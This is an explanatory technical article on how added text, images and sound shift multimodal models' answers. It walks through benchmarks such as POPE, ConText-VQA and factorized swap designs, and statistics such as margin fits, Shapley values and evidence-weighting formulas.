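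Their margin is ln P(Yes) − ln P(No). They plotted each question's margin with the text (m_c) against its margin without the text (m_0) and fitted a straight line by least squares:

m_c = a·m_0 + b

For LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, the fit gave a = 0.55 and b = −1.05 and accounted for 90% of the variance in the new margins (R² = 0.90). The new margin is zero where m_0 = −b/a = 1.05/0.55, or about 1.91. With the text, the model therefore answers "yes" only if its original margin was above 1.91, instead of above 0. A margin of 1.91 corresponds to a probability of 87% for "yes" over "no".

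| Margin without the text | Margin with the text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.55 × 1.5 − 1.05 = −0.23 | changes to "no" |
| 3 | 0.55 × 3 − 1.05 = 0.60 | stays "yes" |

Flips should therefore be common on questions where the model was already undecided. Wang and colleagues split the POPE questions into three groups by the size of the original margin. In the group with the smallest margins, 42.2% of answers flipped, compared with 6.4% in the middle group and 0.1% in the group with the largest margins.

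The intercept b is the margin, after the text is added, of a question on which the model was evenly split. When b is −1.05, the probability of "yes" on that question falls from 50% to 26%. The slope a is the fraction of the difference between two questions' margins that remains after the text is added, so margins that were 4 apart end up about 2.2 apart. Wang and colleagues interpret the slope as how much the model keeps its original visual judgment. However, a least-squares slope also becomes smaller when the points scatter more widely around the line, so a low slope with a poor fit is weak evidence that the margins have shrunk.

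With a slope below one and a negative intercept, every margin moves towards b/(1 − a), which is −2.33 here. On POPE, the average margin was 2.10 for questions whose correct answer was "yes", and it fell by 1.96. It was −2.76 for questions whose correct answer was "no", and it rose by 0.16. An average over all the questions would show a moderate shift towards "no", hiding the larger shift in the first group and the slight shift towards "yes" in the second.

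### Why the relation might be linear

Wang and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on attention, the operation by which these models combine information from different parts of the input. For each token in the input, the model computes a score, takes its exponential and divides by the total of all the exponentials. The results are weights that add up to one. Let Z_O be the total for the image and the question, and Z_C the total for the added text. The image and question then keep a share of the weight equal to

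λ = Z_O / (Z_O + Z_C)

and the text takes the remaining 1 − λ. The output of the operation is a weighted average of what the model would have drawn from the original input and what it draws from the text. If the margin depends linearly on that output, then

m_c ≈ λ·m_0 + (1 − λ)·m_C

where m_C is the margin that the text would produce by itself. This is the fitted line, with a = λ and b = (1 − λ)·m_C.

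The derivation assumes that the added text doesn't change the scores of the original tokens, that the rest of the network is approximately linear, and that one attention step can stand in for many layers. It gives a single line for a whole benchmark only if λ and m_C are also about the same for every question. Wang and colleagues say the account motivates the linear form but does not establish its cause.

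Some of their other results fit the account badly. A longer text should take more of the weight and so lower the slope, but the slope rose slightly, from 0.70 with short passages before the question to 0.73 with medium ones and 0.74 with long ones. The account also implies that the text alone should produce a margin of about −2.3 on POPE. Their measurements with the text, a blank image and no question imply an average of about −0.8. With the question included, the average was about −2.7, which is closer, but the text may not be the only cause of that margin, because "no" is also the correct answer to whether a blank image contains a dog.

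### Reversing the shift

If the line describes a real regularity, it should be possible to undo the effect of the text. Wang and colleagues fitted a and b on one part of a benchmark and applied the inverse to the rest:

corrected margin = (m_c − b) / a

For the question with an original margin of 1.5, the text lowered the margin to about −0.23, and the correction returns it to 1.5. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 86.1% of held-out POPE questions correctly without the text, 78.0% with it and 84.6% after the correction. The share of answers that differed from the originals fell from 16.6% to 6.1%. The values of a and b from POPE also worked on other benchmarks. On MME, they raised accuracy from 68.5% to 76.6%, compared with 78.7% without the text.

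This supports the intercept much more than the slope. The correction divides by a, which is positive and so never changes the sign, and the corrected answer is "yes" whenever m_c is above b. For the yes/no answer, the correction therefore only moves the threshold for "yes" from 0 to about −1.05. On POPE in the neutral condition, shifting the margins alone reached 85.4% accuracy, and the full correction reached 85.5%. Evidence for the slope comes from the margins themselves, where the shift alone explained 76% of the variance on held-out questions and the full line explained 92%. Assuming that the text had no effect still explained 52%, because both margins come from the same picture and question, so a high R² is weaker evidence than it seems.

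The fit is worse for some models and tasks. For Qwen2-VL-7B in the possibly-related condition, R² was 0.63 on AMBER, 0.51 on GQA and 0.42 on MME. R² was also low when the text was related to the question. In a test with more realistic questions, it ranged across the four models from 0.38 to 0.73 with matching text and from 0.36 to 0.57 with corrupted text, compared with 0.58 to 0.92 with irrelevant text. This makes sense because a text about one particular picture moves that item's margin by its own amount, which a single line for all items can't capture.

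Flip rates also differ, for unexplained reasons, between results based on the models' generated answers and results based on the signs of the margins. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE in the possibly-related condition, the rate is 2.3% from generated answers and 16.5% from margins. Wang and colleagues report that the two methods agree on more than 90% of items. If that held both with and without the text, the flip rates could differ by at most 20 points, but on AMBER they differ by 23 (5.7% against 29.1%), so the two sets of results probably differ in more than the scoring method.

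### Whether the text is really irrelevant

The values a = 0.55 and b = −1.05 come from the possibly-related condition, although the paper's main text describes that table as neutral. The difference matters because someone who is told that a caption may describe a picture, and sees no mention of a dog in the caption, has a slight reason to doubt that the picture contains one. The WikiText sentence is unrelated to the image, but the model is told that it may be related, so a shift towards "no" could be reasonable.

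Wang and colleagues ran a control that helps to separate the two. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B the introduction with no sentence after it:

| Text after the POPE question | Accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Possibly related" introduction only | 80.8% | 13.5% |
| "Possibly related" introduction and sentence | 78.2% | 16.5% |
| Neutral introduction only | 85.1% | 6.7% |
| Neutral introduction and sentence | 80.1% | 14.5% |

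Without any added text, accuracy was about 86.4%. In the possibly-related condition, the introduction accounts for most of the loss, and the sentence lowers accuracy by only another 2.6 points. In the neutral condition, the sentence lowers it by 5.0 points and the introduction by little more than 1. The control is imperfect, since a prompt that introduces a caption but doesn't include one is itself odd. Still, the neutral condition is the better evidence about irrelevant text, and it shows an effect. The fit for this condition on POPE was a = 0.71 and b = −1.24, which puts the boundary at 1.76, so a margin of 1.5 still flips to "no" but a margin of 3 does not.

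The push towards "no" depends heavily on the prompt's format. When the possibly-related text came before the question, the intercept was −0.04 and only 3.7% of answers flipped. When the model had to answer "True" or "False", the intercept became positive, and in the possibly-related condition the share of "True" answers rose from 44.1% to 86.6%. If the model had treated the caption as evidence that the object was missing, it should have answered "False" more often. At least part of the effect therefore comes from the answer words and the layout.

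An effect measured against no text at all thus mixes the content of the text with the mere presence of text in that position. In a further experiment on POPE, Wang and colleagues replaced the unrelated sentence with a claim that the object was present or absent, and kept the "possibly related" introduction. The next table shows the average change in the margin for "yes", compared with no text:

| Sentence | Object in the picture | Object not in the picture |
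|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | −1.96 | +0.16 |
| Claims that the object is present | −0.94 | +0.59 |
| Claims that the object is absent | −2.63 | +0.61 |

A true claim that the object is present *lowered* the margin for "yes" by 0.94. By the definition above, the effect toward the cue is negative, as if the model had moved away from the claim. But the claim raised the margin by 1.02 compared with an unrelated sentence in the same position, which makes an unrelated sentence of the same form a useful second baseline. For pictures without the object, the two opposite claims had nearly identical effects, so the model hardly used their content there. Pairing every text with every image can extend this kind of comparison.

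### Persuasion and a starting accuracy of 100%

Most tests of closed models have to rely on accuracy. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) built the ConText-VQA benchmark in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* to measure how often persuasive false text changes a correct answer. They tested seven open-weight models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and four closed ones: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They started with 2,000 multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA and kept the 920 that all eleven models answered correctly.

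For each question, the researchers picked a tempting wrong option and had Gemini 2.5 Pro help write messages arguing for it. One type of message simply insisted on the wrong answer. The others used a false argument, a claim of expertise or emotional language. In one item, the highest bird in the picture is flying, and the messages say it is sitting. After one message, average accuracy fell from 100% to 51.8%, the 48.2% drop reported in the paper's abstract. Individual models kept between 16.3% (GPT-4o-mini) and 84.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of their correct answers.

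Every model starts at 100% accuracy, so answers can only change from right to wrong, and the drop in accuracy equals the flip rate. The disadvantage is that accuracy can fall even if the added text has no effect, because a model may have answered some of the 920 questions correctly by luck and would miss a few of them on a second attempt.

Zhang and colleagues bounded the size of this problem for two of the models by replacing the persuasive message with neutral text of the same length. With the neutral text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 97.8% and GPT-4o scored 99.2%, compared with 64.4% and 69.9% after persuasion. Length and chance together lowered the scores by at most about 2 points, so the content of the messages caused nearly all of the loss.

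The 48.2% is not an estimate for visual questions in general. Keeping only the questions that every model got right favours easy ones, whose answers should be harder to flip. Choosing the wrong option that the models already found most plausible should make the answers easier to flip. Accuracy falls whether a model accepts the message's answer or becomes confused and picks a third option, so the drop doesn't exactly measure how often models follow the text.

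The researchers repeated the persuasion for up to four rounds, continuing only with questions that a model still answered correctly, so accuracy can't rise from one round to the next. Yet the reported accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision-7B under repeated insistence rises from 43.2% in the third round to 61.0% in the fourth, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also recorded the probability that the open-weight models assigned to each answer option. Among the questions on which InternVL3-8B resisted persuasion, the share with more than 99% confidence in the correct answer fell from 84.9% before the first message to 38.8% after the fourth. The text had lowered the model's confidence on many questions that count as complete successes in the accuracy figures.

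### Measuring without log-probabilities

When a provider returns only the answer, a tester can still measure accuracy, the flip table, the yes rate and the text-following rate, but not shifts in the margin that leave the answer unchanged. Repeated sampling reveals some of these shifts. The tester asks the same question many times with and without the text, and compares how often each answer appears. At a sampling temperature of 1 (the setting that leaves the model's probabilities unaltered), the logarithm of the ratio between two answers' frequencies estimates the margin. The estimate works best when the margin is near zero. Twenty identical answers are compatible with any probability above about 86%, so the tester cannot use them to distinguish between margins above roughly 1.8.

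Sampling also produces flips unrelated to the text. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, studied this in text-only models that make simulated clinical decisions, but the arithmetic applies to any two-way answer. They gave six models the same input repeatedly and found that between 2.5% and 23.7% of decisions differed between pairs of runs, depending on the model. Setting the temperature to 0, which makes the model always choose the most probable token, removed the differences for three of four models that they ran themselves, but a model hosted by a provider still gave different decisions across runs. A tester therefore has to measure this background rate on the same system and settings as the main test.

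The flip rate is a blunt instrument even when the background rate is known. Suppose a text lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.8 to 0.6, and the tester draws one answer with the text and one without. The two answers will differ with probability

0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44

Two draws without the text differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and two draws with the text differ with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so the average background rate is 0.40. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that a real effect adds only its square to this average. A 20-point effect therefore adds 0.2², or 4 points, which gives a flip rate of 0.44. A flip rate close to the background rate doesn't prove that the text had no effect.

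The direction of the flips is much more informative. On 100 such items, about 32 answers would change from "yes" to "no" and 12 from "no" to "yes". McNemar's test gives χ² = (20 − 1)²/44, or about 8.2, which is clearly significant even with only one answer per item in each condition. The test can still miss an effect if the text pushes some items towards "yes" and others equally far towards "no". The tester has to sort the items beforehand by the answer the text supports, or sample each item many times, to detect such an effect.

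## Separating the effect of the text from the effect of the image

The comparisons so far change the text and keep the image fixed. They show how much the text changes the answer for that image, but not whether the image has a larger effect, or whether the same text would have a larger effect with a different image. Answering those questions requires changing the image too. The result then depends on which text or image replaces the original, and a different replacement can reverse the sign of the result.

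### Four ways to change an input

Suppose an item pairs a photograph of a blue sky with a passage that correctly describes the sky as clear and blue. A tester can change either input in four ways:

| Intervention | Passage | Photograph | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | None | None, or a blank image | Having the input against not having it |
| Corruption | Words missing or out of order | Heavy noise or covered areas | Intact evidence against damaged evidence |
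| Irrelevant replacement | An encyclopaedia passage | A photograph of a kitchen | Relevant content against unrelated content |
| Swap | A passage about an overcast sky | A photograph of a grey sky | Evidence for one answer against evidence for another |

Removing the image changes the task as well as the evidence. Without the photograph, "What colour is the sky?" becomes a question about skies in general, and a model can answer "blue" from patterns in its training data. Substituting a blank image can also affect the answer, because when the question is whether an object is present, a blank image supports "no".

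Corrupting an input keeps it in place, but the tester has to check how much evidence survives. A passage that has lost most of its words may still contain "blue". Replacing the input with an irrelevant one isolates the effect of its content, as the unrelated sentences did in the POPE experiment. Only a swap supplies evidence for a specific different answer, so the tester knows beforehand how the answer should change.

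### A baseline that changes the sign

In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared removing an input with corrupting it, using 273 multiple-choice questions that each had text, sound and either a video or an image. They tested six versions of Google's Gemini and eight other models, including Qwen2.5-Omni at 3 and 7 billion parameters. Their most severe corruptions included dropping 70% of the words, adding heavy noise to the images and silencing 70% of the recording.

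One of the models, MiniCPM-o 4.5, answered 74.5% of the questions correctly with every input intact. The table gives its accuracy after removal and after the most damaging of the severe corruptions:

| Input changed | Corrupted | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 61.4% | 59.5% |
| Sound | 65.6% | 70.0% |

The damaged text and the damaged recording both reduce performance compared with intact inputs. Compared with no input, the damaged text improves performance by 1.9 points, while the damaged recording still reduces it by 4.5. Whether the damaged text helps or harms therefore depends on the baseline the tester chooses.

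Kang and colleagues subtract the accuracy with a corrupted input from the accuracy without that input, so a positive result means that corruption did more harm than removal. The average difference across the 14 models is −4.27 points for text, +1.93 for images and +2.69 for sound, and the sign for each type of input is the same in every model. The text in this experiment includes the wording of the question, so the −4.27 does not measure the effect of a textual cue alone.

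The image figure is doubtful because it doesn't fit the accuracies published with it. Severe noise was the most damaging severe image corruption for all 14 models, yet they scored about 1.2 points higher on average with noisy images than with no images, which is opposite in sign to the published figure. The same calculation for text and sound, using the most damaging severe corruption of each, gives −4.1 and +2.4, close to the published values.

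The result for sound may underestimate the harm caused by corruption. Annotators discarded 56% of the most heavily muted recordings and 48% of the most heavily cut ones because they could no longer interpret them, and the remaining items were probably easier. A damaged recording can be worse than none, possibly because a model treats the silence as evidence that nothing happened.

In a separate probe, Kang and colleagues inserted intact but unrelated text, images or sound, and accuracy fell by 13.1 points. That figure pools the three kinds of input, so we can't tell from it how much of the loss came from text. In Le and colleagues' experiment, irrelevant text changed accuracy by less than 2 points.

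### The two-by-two swap

In *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, Ma and Lin (2026) use a method called the Factorized Modality Diagnostic. It starts with two real items that share a question but have different answers, and runs the model on all four combinations of their images and sounds. Ma and Lin did not test text, but the method also applies to text because the calculation works for any two inputs that a tester can swap independently.

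In an invented example, the photograph and passage in the original item both depict a blue sky, and those in its partner both depict a grey one. Each margin is the score for "blue" minus the score for "grey", so a positive margin means the model scores "blue" higher.

| | Blue-sky passage (original) | Grey-sky passage (swapped) |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue-sky photograph (original)** | 4 | −1 |
| **Grey-sky photograph (swapped)** | 2 | −5 |

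Swapping the passage lowers the margin by 5 (from 4 to −1) with the original photograph and by 7 (from 2 to −5) with the grey one. The main effect of the text is the average of these two changes, 6. Replacing the original photograph with the grey one lowers the margin by 2 with the original passage and by 4 with the swapped passage, so the main effect of the image is 3.

In the general formulas, the first letter after m stands for the source of the image and the second for the source of the text, with o for original and s for swapped:

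text effect = ½[(m_oo − m_os) + (m_so − m_ss)]

image effect = ½[(m_oo − m_so) + (m_os − m_ss)]

interaction = ½(m_oo − m_os − m_so + m_ss)

The interaction measures how much the effect of one input depends on the other. Here it is ½(4 + 1 − 2 − 5) = −1, because the passage has a smaller effect beside the original photograph (5) than beside the grey one (7). The sign of the interaction depends on which item the tester calls the original. If the tester starts from the grey-sky item and reverses the margin to match, the interaction is +1, while the main effects remain 6 and 3. Ma and Lin fix the sign by always treating the item whose answer is "yes" as the original.

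A tester who swapped only one input at a time would have three margins, 4, −1 and 2, and would report a text effect of 5 and an image effect of 2. But the fourth margin, with both inputs swapped, could still have any value. If it were 1 instead of −5, the main effect of the text would be 3 and that of the image would be zero, because the grey photograph would lower the margin by 2 beside one passage and raise it by 2 beside the other.

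The question asks about the sky in the photograph, which makes the image the designated modality, so a model that answered only from the image would have a text effect of zero. Ma and Lin summarise the departure from this ideal with the Shortcut Index, the share of the total effect that comes from the input the question does not ask about:

Shortcut Index = |effect of the other input| / (|effect of the designated input| + |effect of the other input|)

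In the example, the index is 6/(3 + 6), or 0.67. An index of 0 means the passage had no effect, and 0.5 means it had as much effect as the photograph.

The method needs several items that share a question but have different answers. Ma and Lin could keep only 387 of 2,521 candidate questions from MUSIC-AVQA, a dataset about musical performances. A tester working with captions would face the same difficulty, because many questions about photographs apply to just one picture.

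### What the swap showed for images and sound

A typical question in Ma and Lin's test is "Is there a cello sound?" In a mismatched combination, the image may show a cello while a trumpet plays. For 65 such questions about sound, with two pairs of items each, they obtained these results:

| Model | Effect of the sound | Effect of the image | Shortcut Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.64 | 1.68 | 0.48 |
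| HumanOmniV2 (Qwen2.5-Omni with further training) | 1.59 | 1.40 | 0.50 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 1.57 | 1.88 | 0.55 |

When a question was about the sound, the image shifted the answer about as much as the sound did. On 27 questions about the image, the image had more than twice the effect of the sound in all three models. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the image's effect was 5.01 and the sound's was 1.57. The models' answers therefore depended on which input the question was about, although the other input still influenced them.

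The near-equality doesn't hold for all sounds. On 104 questions about everyday sounds from another dataset, AVQA, the index was 0.29 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.30 for HumanOmniV2. Ma and Lin call the shortcut "pervasive", but its size depends on the kind of sound.

For Qwen2.5-Omni on the music questions, the interaction was −0.48. Swapping the image changed the margin by about 1.2 when the sound supported "yes" and by about 2.2 when it supported "no". Testing the swap with only one of these sounds would have given an image effect well below or well above the average of 1.68.

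Ma and Lin then trained a version of Qwen2.5-Omni on such four-way grids, where the designated input determined the correct answer. On 128 held-out questions about sound, the model's Shortcut Index fell from 0.56 to 0.22. When the inputs conflicted, its written answers followed the sound more often, by 13.7 percentage points.

They also compared training on grids with training that drops one input instead of swapping it. The model followed the sound on 61.3% of conflicting combinations after training on grids and on 43.8% after training with dropped inputs, compared with 42.8% before either. Training with missing inputs apparently did little to prepare the model for misleading ones, which is another reason not to treat removal and swapping as interchangeable.

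### Interactions and accuracy

An interaction in the margins does not necessarily change any answers. EMAP, which Jack Hessel and Lillian Lee introduced in 2020, tests whether it does by removing the interactions from a model's scores. The tester runs the model on every pairing of a set of texts with a set of images. The new score for a pairing is the average score for its text across all images, plus the average for its image across all texts, minus the overall average.

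In the sky example, the averages are 3 and −3 for the two passages, 1.5 and −1.5 for the two photographs, and 0 overall. The new scores are therefore:

| Combination | Original margin | Margin without the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Both original | 4 | 4.5 |
| Text swapped | −1 | −1.5 |
| Image swapped | 2 | 1.5 |
| Both swapped | −5 | −4.5 |

Every sign stays the same, so the interaction changes the margins but not the answers. Hessel and Lee found a similar pattern on seven image-and-text classification tasks, where removing the interactions often lowered accuracy only slightly or not at all. High accuracy on such a task is therefore weak evidence that a model relates the text to the image. They tested classifiers from 2020, so the result may not hold for today's multimodal models.

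Interactions calculated from accuracy are harder to interpret. Kang and colleagues corrupted several inputs at once for four of their models. With both text and images corrupted, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 71.4% accuracy, compared with the 59.9% predicted by adding the two separate losses. The joint loss was smaller than the sum of the separate losses in all 16 combinations of model and corrupted inputs, although five of the differences were not statistically significant.

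Part of this gap may come from how accuracy is counted. If damaged text already makes an answer wrong, damaging the image as well can't lower accuracy further on that question, so the losses in accuracy can overlap even when the two effects on the margin add up exactly.

### Shapley values

Three inputs make eight combinations of original and replaced material, and the number doubles with each further input. Shapley values, from game theory, reduce the model's scores on these combinations to one number per input. A tester starts with every input replaced, restores the originals one by one, and records how much the score changes each time. An input's Shapley value is the average score change from restoring it, taken over all possible orders.

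With two inputs, there are two orders. In the sky example, the margin starts at −5. If the passage comes first, it raises the margin to 2, a gain of 7. If the photograph comes first, it raises the margin to −1, and the passage then raises it to 4, a gain of 5. The passage's Shapley value is the average of its two gains, 6, and the photograph's, calculated the same way, is 3. They add up to the whole change from −5 to 4. For two inputs and a swapped baseline, Shapley values are therefore the same as the main effects.

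*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, 2026) tested models on video, sound and text. It presented each of 27 subjects, such as a barking dog or someone playing the guitar, in all three forms. People recognised the subjects from any one form 93 to 95% of the time, so by that measure the forms were about equally informative. A model had to recognise the subject and recall a fact about it, such as the number of strings on a guitar. For each of 255 questions, the researchers replaced every possible subset of the inputs with material about other subjects.

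Al Nazi and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, GPT-4o-mini and seven open-weight models. Text had the largest Shapley value in all ten models, and sound had a negative value in seven of the ten. They conclude that sound is harmful in most of the models.

Their average accuracies show where the negative values come from. These are the averages over the ten models with AI-generated video and sound and no instruction to reason first:

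| Inputs left intact | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All three | 90.0% |
| Text and video | 89.2% |
| Text and sound | 83.9% |
| Video and sound | 70.5% |
| Text only | 79.6% |
| Video only | 68.7% |
| Sound only | 36.4% |
| None | 52.6% |

Of the six possible orders, sound comes first in two, last in two, and second in the other two, once after video and once after text. Its Shapley value for these averages is

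⅓(36.4 − 52.6) + ⅙(70.5 − 68.7) + ⅙(83.9 − 79.6) + ⅓(90.0 − 89.2) ≈ −4.1

Only the first term is negative. It compares accuracy when only the sound is intact with accuracy when no input is intact, and the correct answers differ between these conditions. The correct answer is nearly always the fact about the original subject when one input is intact, but nearly always the option to abstain when all three are replaced. The 52.6% therefore mostly measures how often the models declined to answer.

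The value for sound would be positive if that baseline were below about 40%. The baseline would probably be that low if only the original fact counted as correct, because none of the inputs would then support the correct answer. The negative values are therefore weak evidence that sound misled the models. Still, 36.4% is a poor result, since people could identify the subject from the sound alone. It suggests that models make little use of a correct recording when the text and the video are about something else.

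### Shares that hide the direction

The same averages give Shapley values of 26.8 for text, 14.7 for video and −4.1 for sound. Dividing the absolute values by their sum gives shares of 59%, 32% and 9%. Because this drops the signs, sound's negative value looks like a small positive contribution.

MM-SHAP, a score that Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank published in 2023, measures how much a model uses text and how much it uses images. It calculates a Shapley value for each text token and image patch, adds up the absolute values separately for text and image, and reports each one's share of the total. The score doesn't depend on whether the model's answer is correct, so it can also be used when the model fails. But if one word in a caption raises the model's output by 2 and another lowers it by 2, the text counts as much as if both words had raised it by 2. A high text share can therefore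 come from text that helps, harms or has no net effect.

The Shortcut Index has the same weakness because it also uses absolute values. After training on grids, the average image effect on the 65 questions about sound was only about 0.07, yet the index was still about 0.19. The effect was positive for some questions and negative for others, so it cancelled out in the average but not in the index. Random variation in the margins alone would give an index near 0.5 if it were equally large for both inputs. The index is informative only alongside the signed effects, which Ma and Lin also report.

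### Are the inputs too unnatural?

Videos of a cello with the sound of a trumpet are rare, and so are blank photographs with questions about their contents. A model may react to the strangeness of such inputs. If so, the measured effects would be weak evidence of how it behaves with ordinary ones.

The two-by-two design removes one form of this problem. Suppose any mismatch between text and image lowers the model's margin for "blue" by 2. The two mismatched cells in the sky example change from −1 and 2 to −3 and 0, but the text effect stays at 6 and the image effect at 3. Only the interaction changes, from −1 to 1.

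Confusion doesn't cancel in the same way. If the mismatch left the model completely undecided, both of those margins would be 0, both main effects would be 4.5 and the Shortcut Index would be 0.5. An index of 0.5 can therefore mean that the model relies equally on both inputs or that it is undecided when they conflict.

Ma and Lin's questions about images help rule out confusion as the whole explanation. Those questions used the same kind of mismatched inputs, and the image's share of the total effect was 0.72 to 0.80, well above one half. Ma and Lin also shuffled the images and recordings among the questions 1,000 times. The average effects were then close to zero, so the original effects depended on what the images and recordings contained.

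Kang and colleagues had human judges check 19,944 corrupted images and recordings and keep the 80.5% they could still interpret. They also compared people with models on items whose original answer remained defensible. The worst corruption of a single input lowered human accuracy by 1.5 to 2.2 points and model accuracy by 7.0 to 11.0 points, so most of the models' loss was not caused by questions becoming unanswerable.

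The objection that mismatched inputs are unrealistic is weaker for swapped text than for swapped sound. Search systems retrieve pages about the wrong subject, and people attach old captions to new photographs, so pairing a real passage with the wrong picture resembles a mistake that will occur in real use.

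## Following the text versus giving it too much weight

Swapping a passage for its opposite shows how far text can move a model's answer. Researchers often draw a stronger conclusion, that models trust text too much. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, called this "blind faith in text". Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. When the text and the image support different answers, models usually give the text's answer.
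2. The text and the image provided equally strong evidence.
3. Therefore, models give text too much weight.

Deng and colleagues measured how often models follow the text, but they did not make the image and the text equally informative. Their results therefore don't show that models give the text too much weight. If a scanned invoice is too blurred to read, for example, it is sensible for a model to take the invoice number from a clearly written passage.

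### How often models follow the text

Deng and colleagues used 5,500 questions about everyday photographs (VQAv2), scanned documents (DocVQA), mathematical figures (MathVista) and the brands shown in screenshots of web pages. For the photographs, documents and figures, GPT-4o wrote one description that led to the correct answer and a similar one that led to a wrong answer. For the web pages, the text was the page's HTML, and the corrupted version contained another brand's name. A sentence before the text warned the model that the text might contain errors.

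Each model answered from the image alone, from the text alone and from both. The researchers kept the items on which the two single-input answers differed, and calculated

text preference ratio = text-only answers / (text-only answers + image-only answers)

where the counts are the number of times the model, given both inputs, repeated each of its single-input answers. The table gives the ratio with corrupted text, in per cent, for the ten models, all from 2024.

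| Model | Photographs | Documents | Mathematics | Brands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 9.6 | 3.2 | 29.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 27.1 | 18.0 | 49.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.4 | 52.1 | 80.3 | 7.5 |
| Claude Haiku | 82.7 | 47.7 | 77.4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29.2 | 37.4 | 70.2 | 3.0 |
| Phi3.5 | 74.1 | 40.5 | 80.2 | 50.5 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 59.4 | 57.2 | 60.6 | 60.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 85.5 | 87.8 | 84.2 | 59.2 |
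| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 74.4 | 86.8 | 80.8 | 40.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 67.6 | 82.7 | 67.6 | 23.5 |

The ratio is above 50% in 23 of the 40 cells. "Usually" fairly describes the LLaVA-NeXT models and Molmo, but GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet stay below 50% on all four tests. "Blind" fits LLaVA-NeXT-7B best. On the photographs, its ratio is 86.3% with matching text and 85.5% with corrupted text, so the model hardly distinguishes between them.

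The ratio leaves out answers that match neither single-input answer, so it can miss a large loss of accuracy. On the photographs, corrupted text lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy from 85.5% to 50.8%, although its ratio was only 29.2%. Many of its answers probably matched neither input. The ratio also covers different items for different models, because which items count depends on each model's answers.

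Deng and colleagues' checks of their texts cast doubt on the premise that the image and the text provide equal evidence. GPT-4o answered 78.4% of the photograph questions correctly from the image alone and 90.1% from the matching text alone. The figures were 66.9% and 84.4% for Claude Sonnet, and 76.3% and 89.0% for Molmo. The corrupted texts had a similar sentence structure to the matching ones, so they were probably about as easy to use.

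The researchers also found that certainty affected which input the models followed. They measured certainty as the average probability a model gave to the tokens of its own answer when it had only one input, and they split the items into three groups by certainty for each input. Models tended to give the text's answer when they were certain from the text and uncertain from the image, and the image's answer when the reverse was true. When they were uncertain from both, they often gave some other answer. A fixed preference for text wouldn't produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show how much weight the models gave each input.

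### Separating evidence from weight

Psychologists had a similar dispute about human perception. In the ventriloquism effect, people hear a voice as coming from where they see a matching movement, and psychologists at first explained such illusions as one sense dominating another. Later experimenters degraded what people could see and found that the dominant sense could change. Barua and colleagues adapted a formula from this research to multimodal models.

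The formula needs four margins for each item. In the sky example, a positive margin favours the passage's answer, "grey", over the photograph's, "blue":

- π_0, with only the question
- s_T, with the question and the passage
- s_V, with the question and the photograph
- s_J, with all three

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a belief. In logarithms, the margin after the evidence equals the margin before it plus a term for how much more probable the evidence is under one answer than under the other. For the passage and the photograph separately, this gives

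s_T = π_0 + e_T, so e_T = s_T − π_0

s_V = π_0 + e_V, so e_V = s_V − π_0

Suppose the model slightly favours "blue" from the question alone (π_0 = −0.5), favours "grey" after the passage (s_T = 3.5) and favours "blue" after the photograph (s_V = −3.5). The evidence strengths are then e_T = 4 for the passage and e_V = −3 for the photograph.

To combine them, Barua and colleagues assume that the two inputs are independent once the answer is fixed. The probability of seeing both is then the product of their separate probabilities, and the logarithms add up:

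s_J = e_T + e_V + π_0

In the example, s_J is 4 − 3 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the model should answer "grey". Adding s_T and s_V directly would count the prior twice. The independence assumption would be wrong if, for instance, someone had written the passage while looking at the same badly exposed photograph, because the two inputs would then share an error.

A real model may not count each input fully when both are present. Barua and colleagues therefore give each one an integration weight:

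s_J = β_T·e_T + β_V·e_V + π_0

With β_T = 0.5 and β_V = 0.8, the margin in the example becomes 2 − 2.4 − 0.5 = −0.9, and the answer changes to "blue". The ratio β_T/β_V shows whether the model counts a unit of text evidence more or less than a unit of visual evidence. The evidence strengths vary by item, while the weights are the same for all items in a dataset.

### Testing the formula

Barua and colleagues tested the formula on conditions they had not used to fit it, because a formula with two adjustable weights could fit many results without describing how a model behaves. They blurred each image at six levels, from none to a radius of 32 pixels, and replaced 0% to 100% of the words in each passage with random ones, also at six levels. Combining these levels gave 36 versions of each of the 2,765 conflicts.

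They tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash. For each model and dataset, they fitted the weights on the 11 conditions in which at most one input was degraded. They then predicted the margins for 416 other conflicts in the 25 conditions in which both inputs were degraded. The table compares the formula with four rival rules by the share of variance explained (R²), averaged over the three datasets.

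| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the input with the larger margin | 0.609 | 0.452 | 0.472 | 0.592 |
| Add the evidence, both weights fixed at 1 | 0.717 | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.625 |
| Add the evidence, two fitted weights | 0.852 | 0.800 | 0.692 | 0.860 |
| Two fitted weights and an interaction | 0.851 | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.860 |
| Two fitted weights, a fitted prior weight and a constant | 0.852 | 0.817 | 0.690 | 0.866 |

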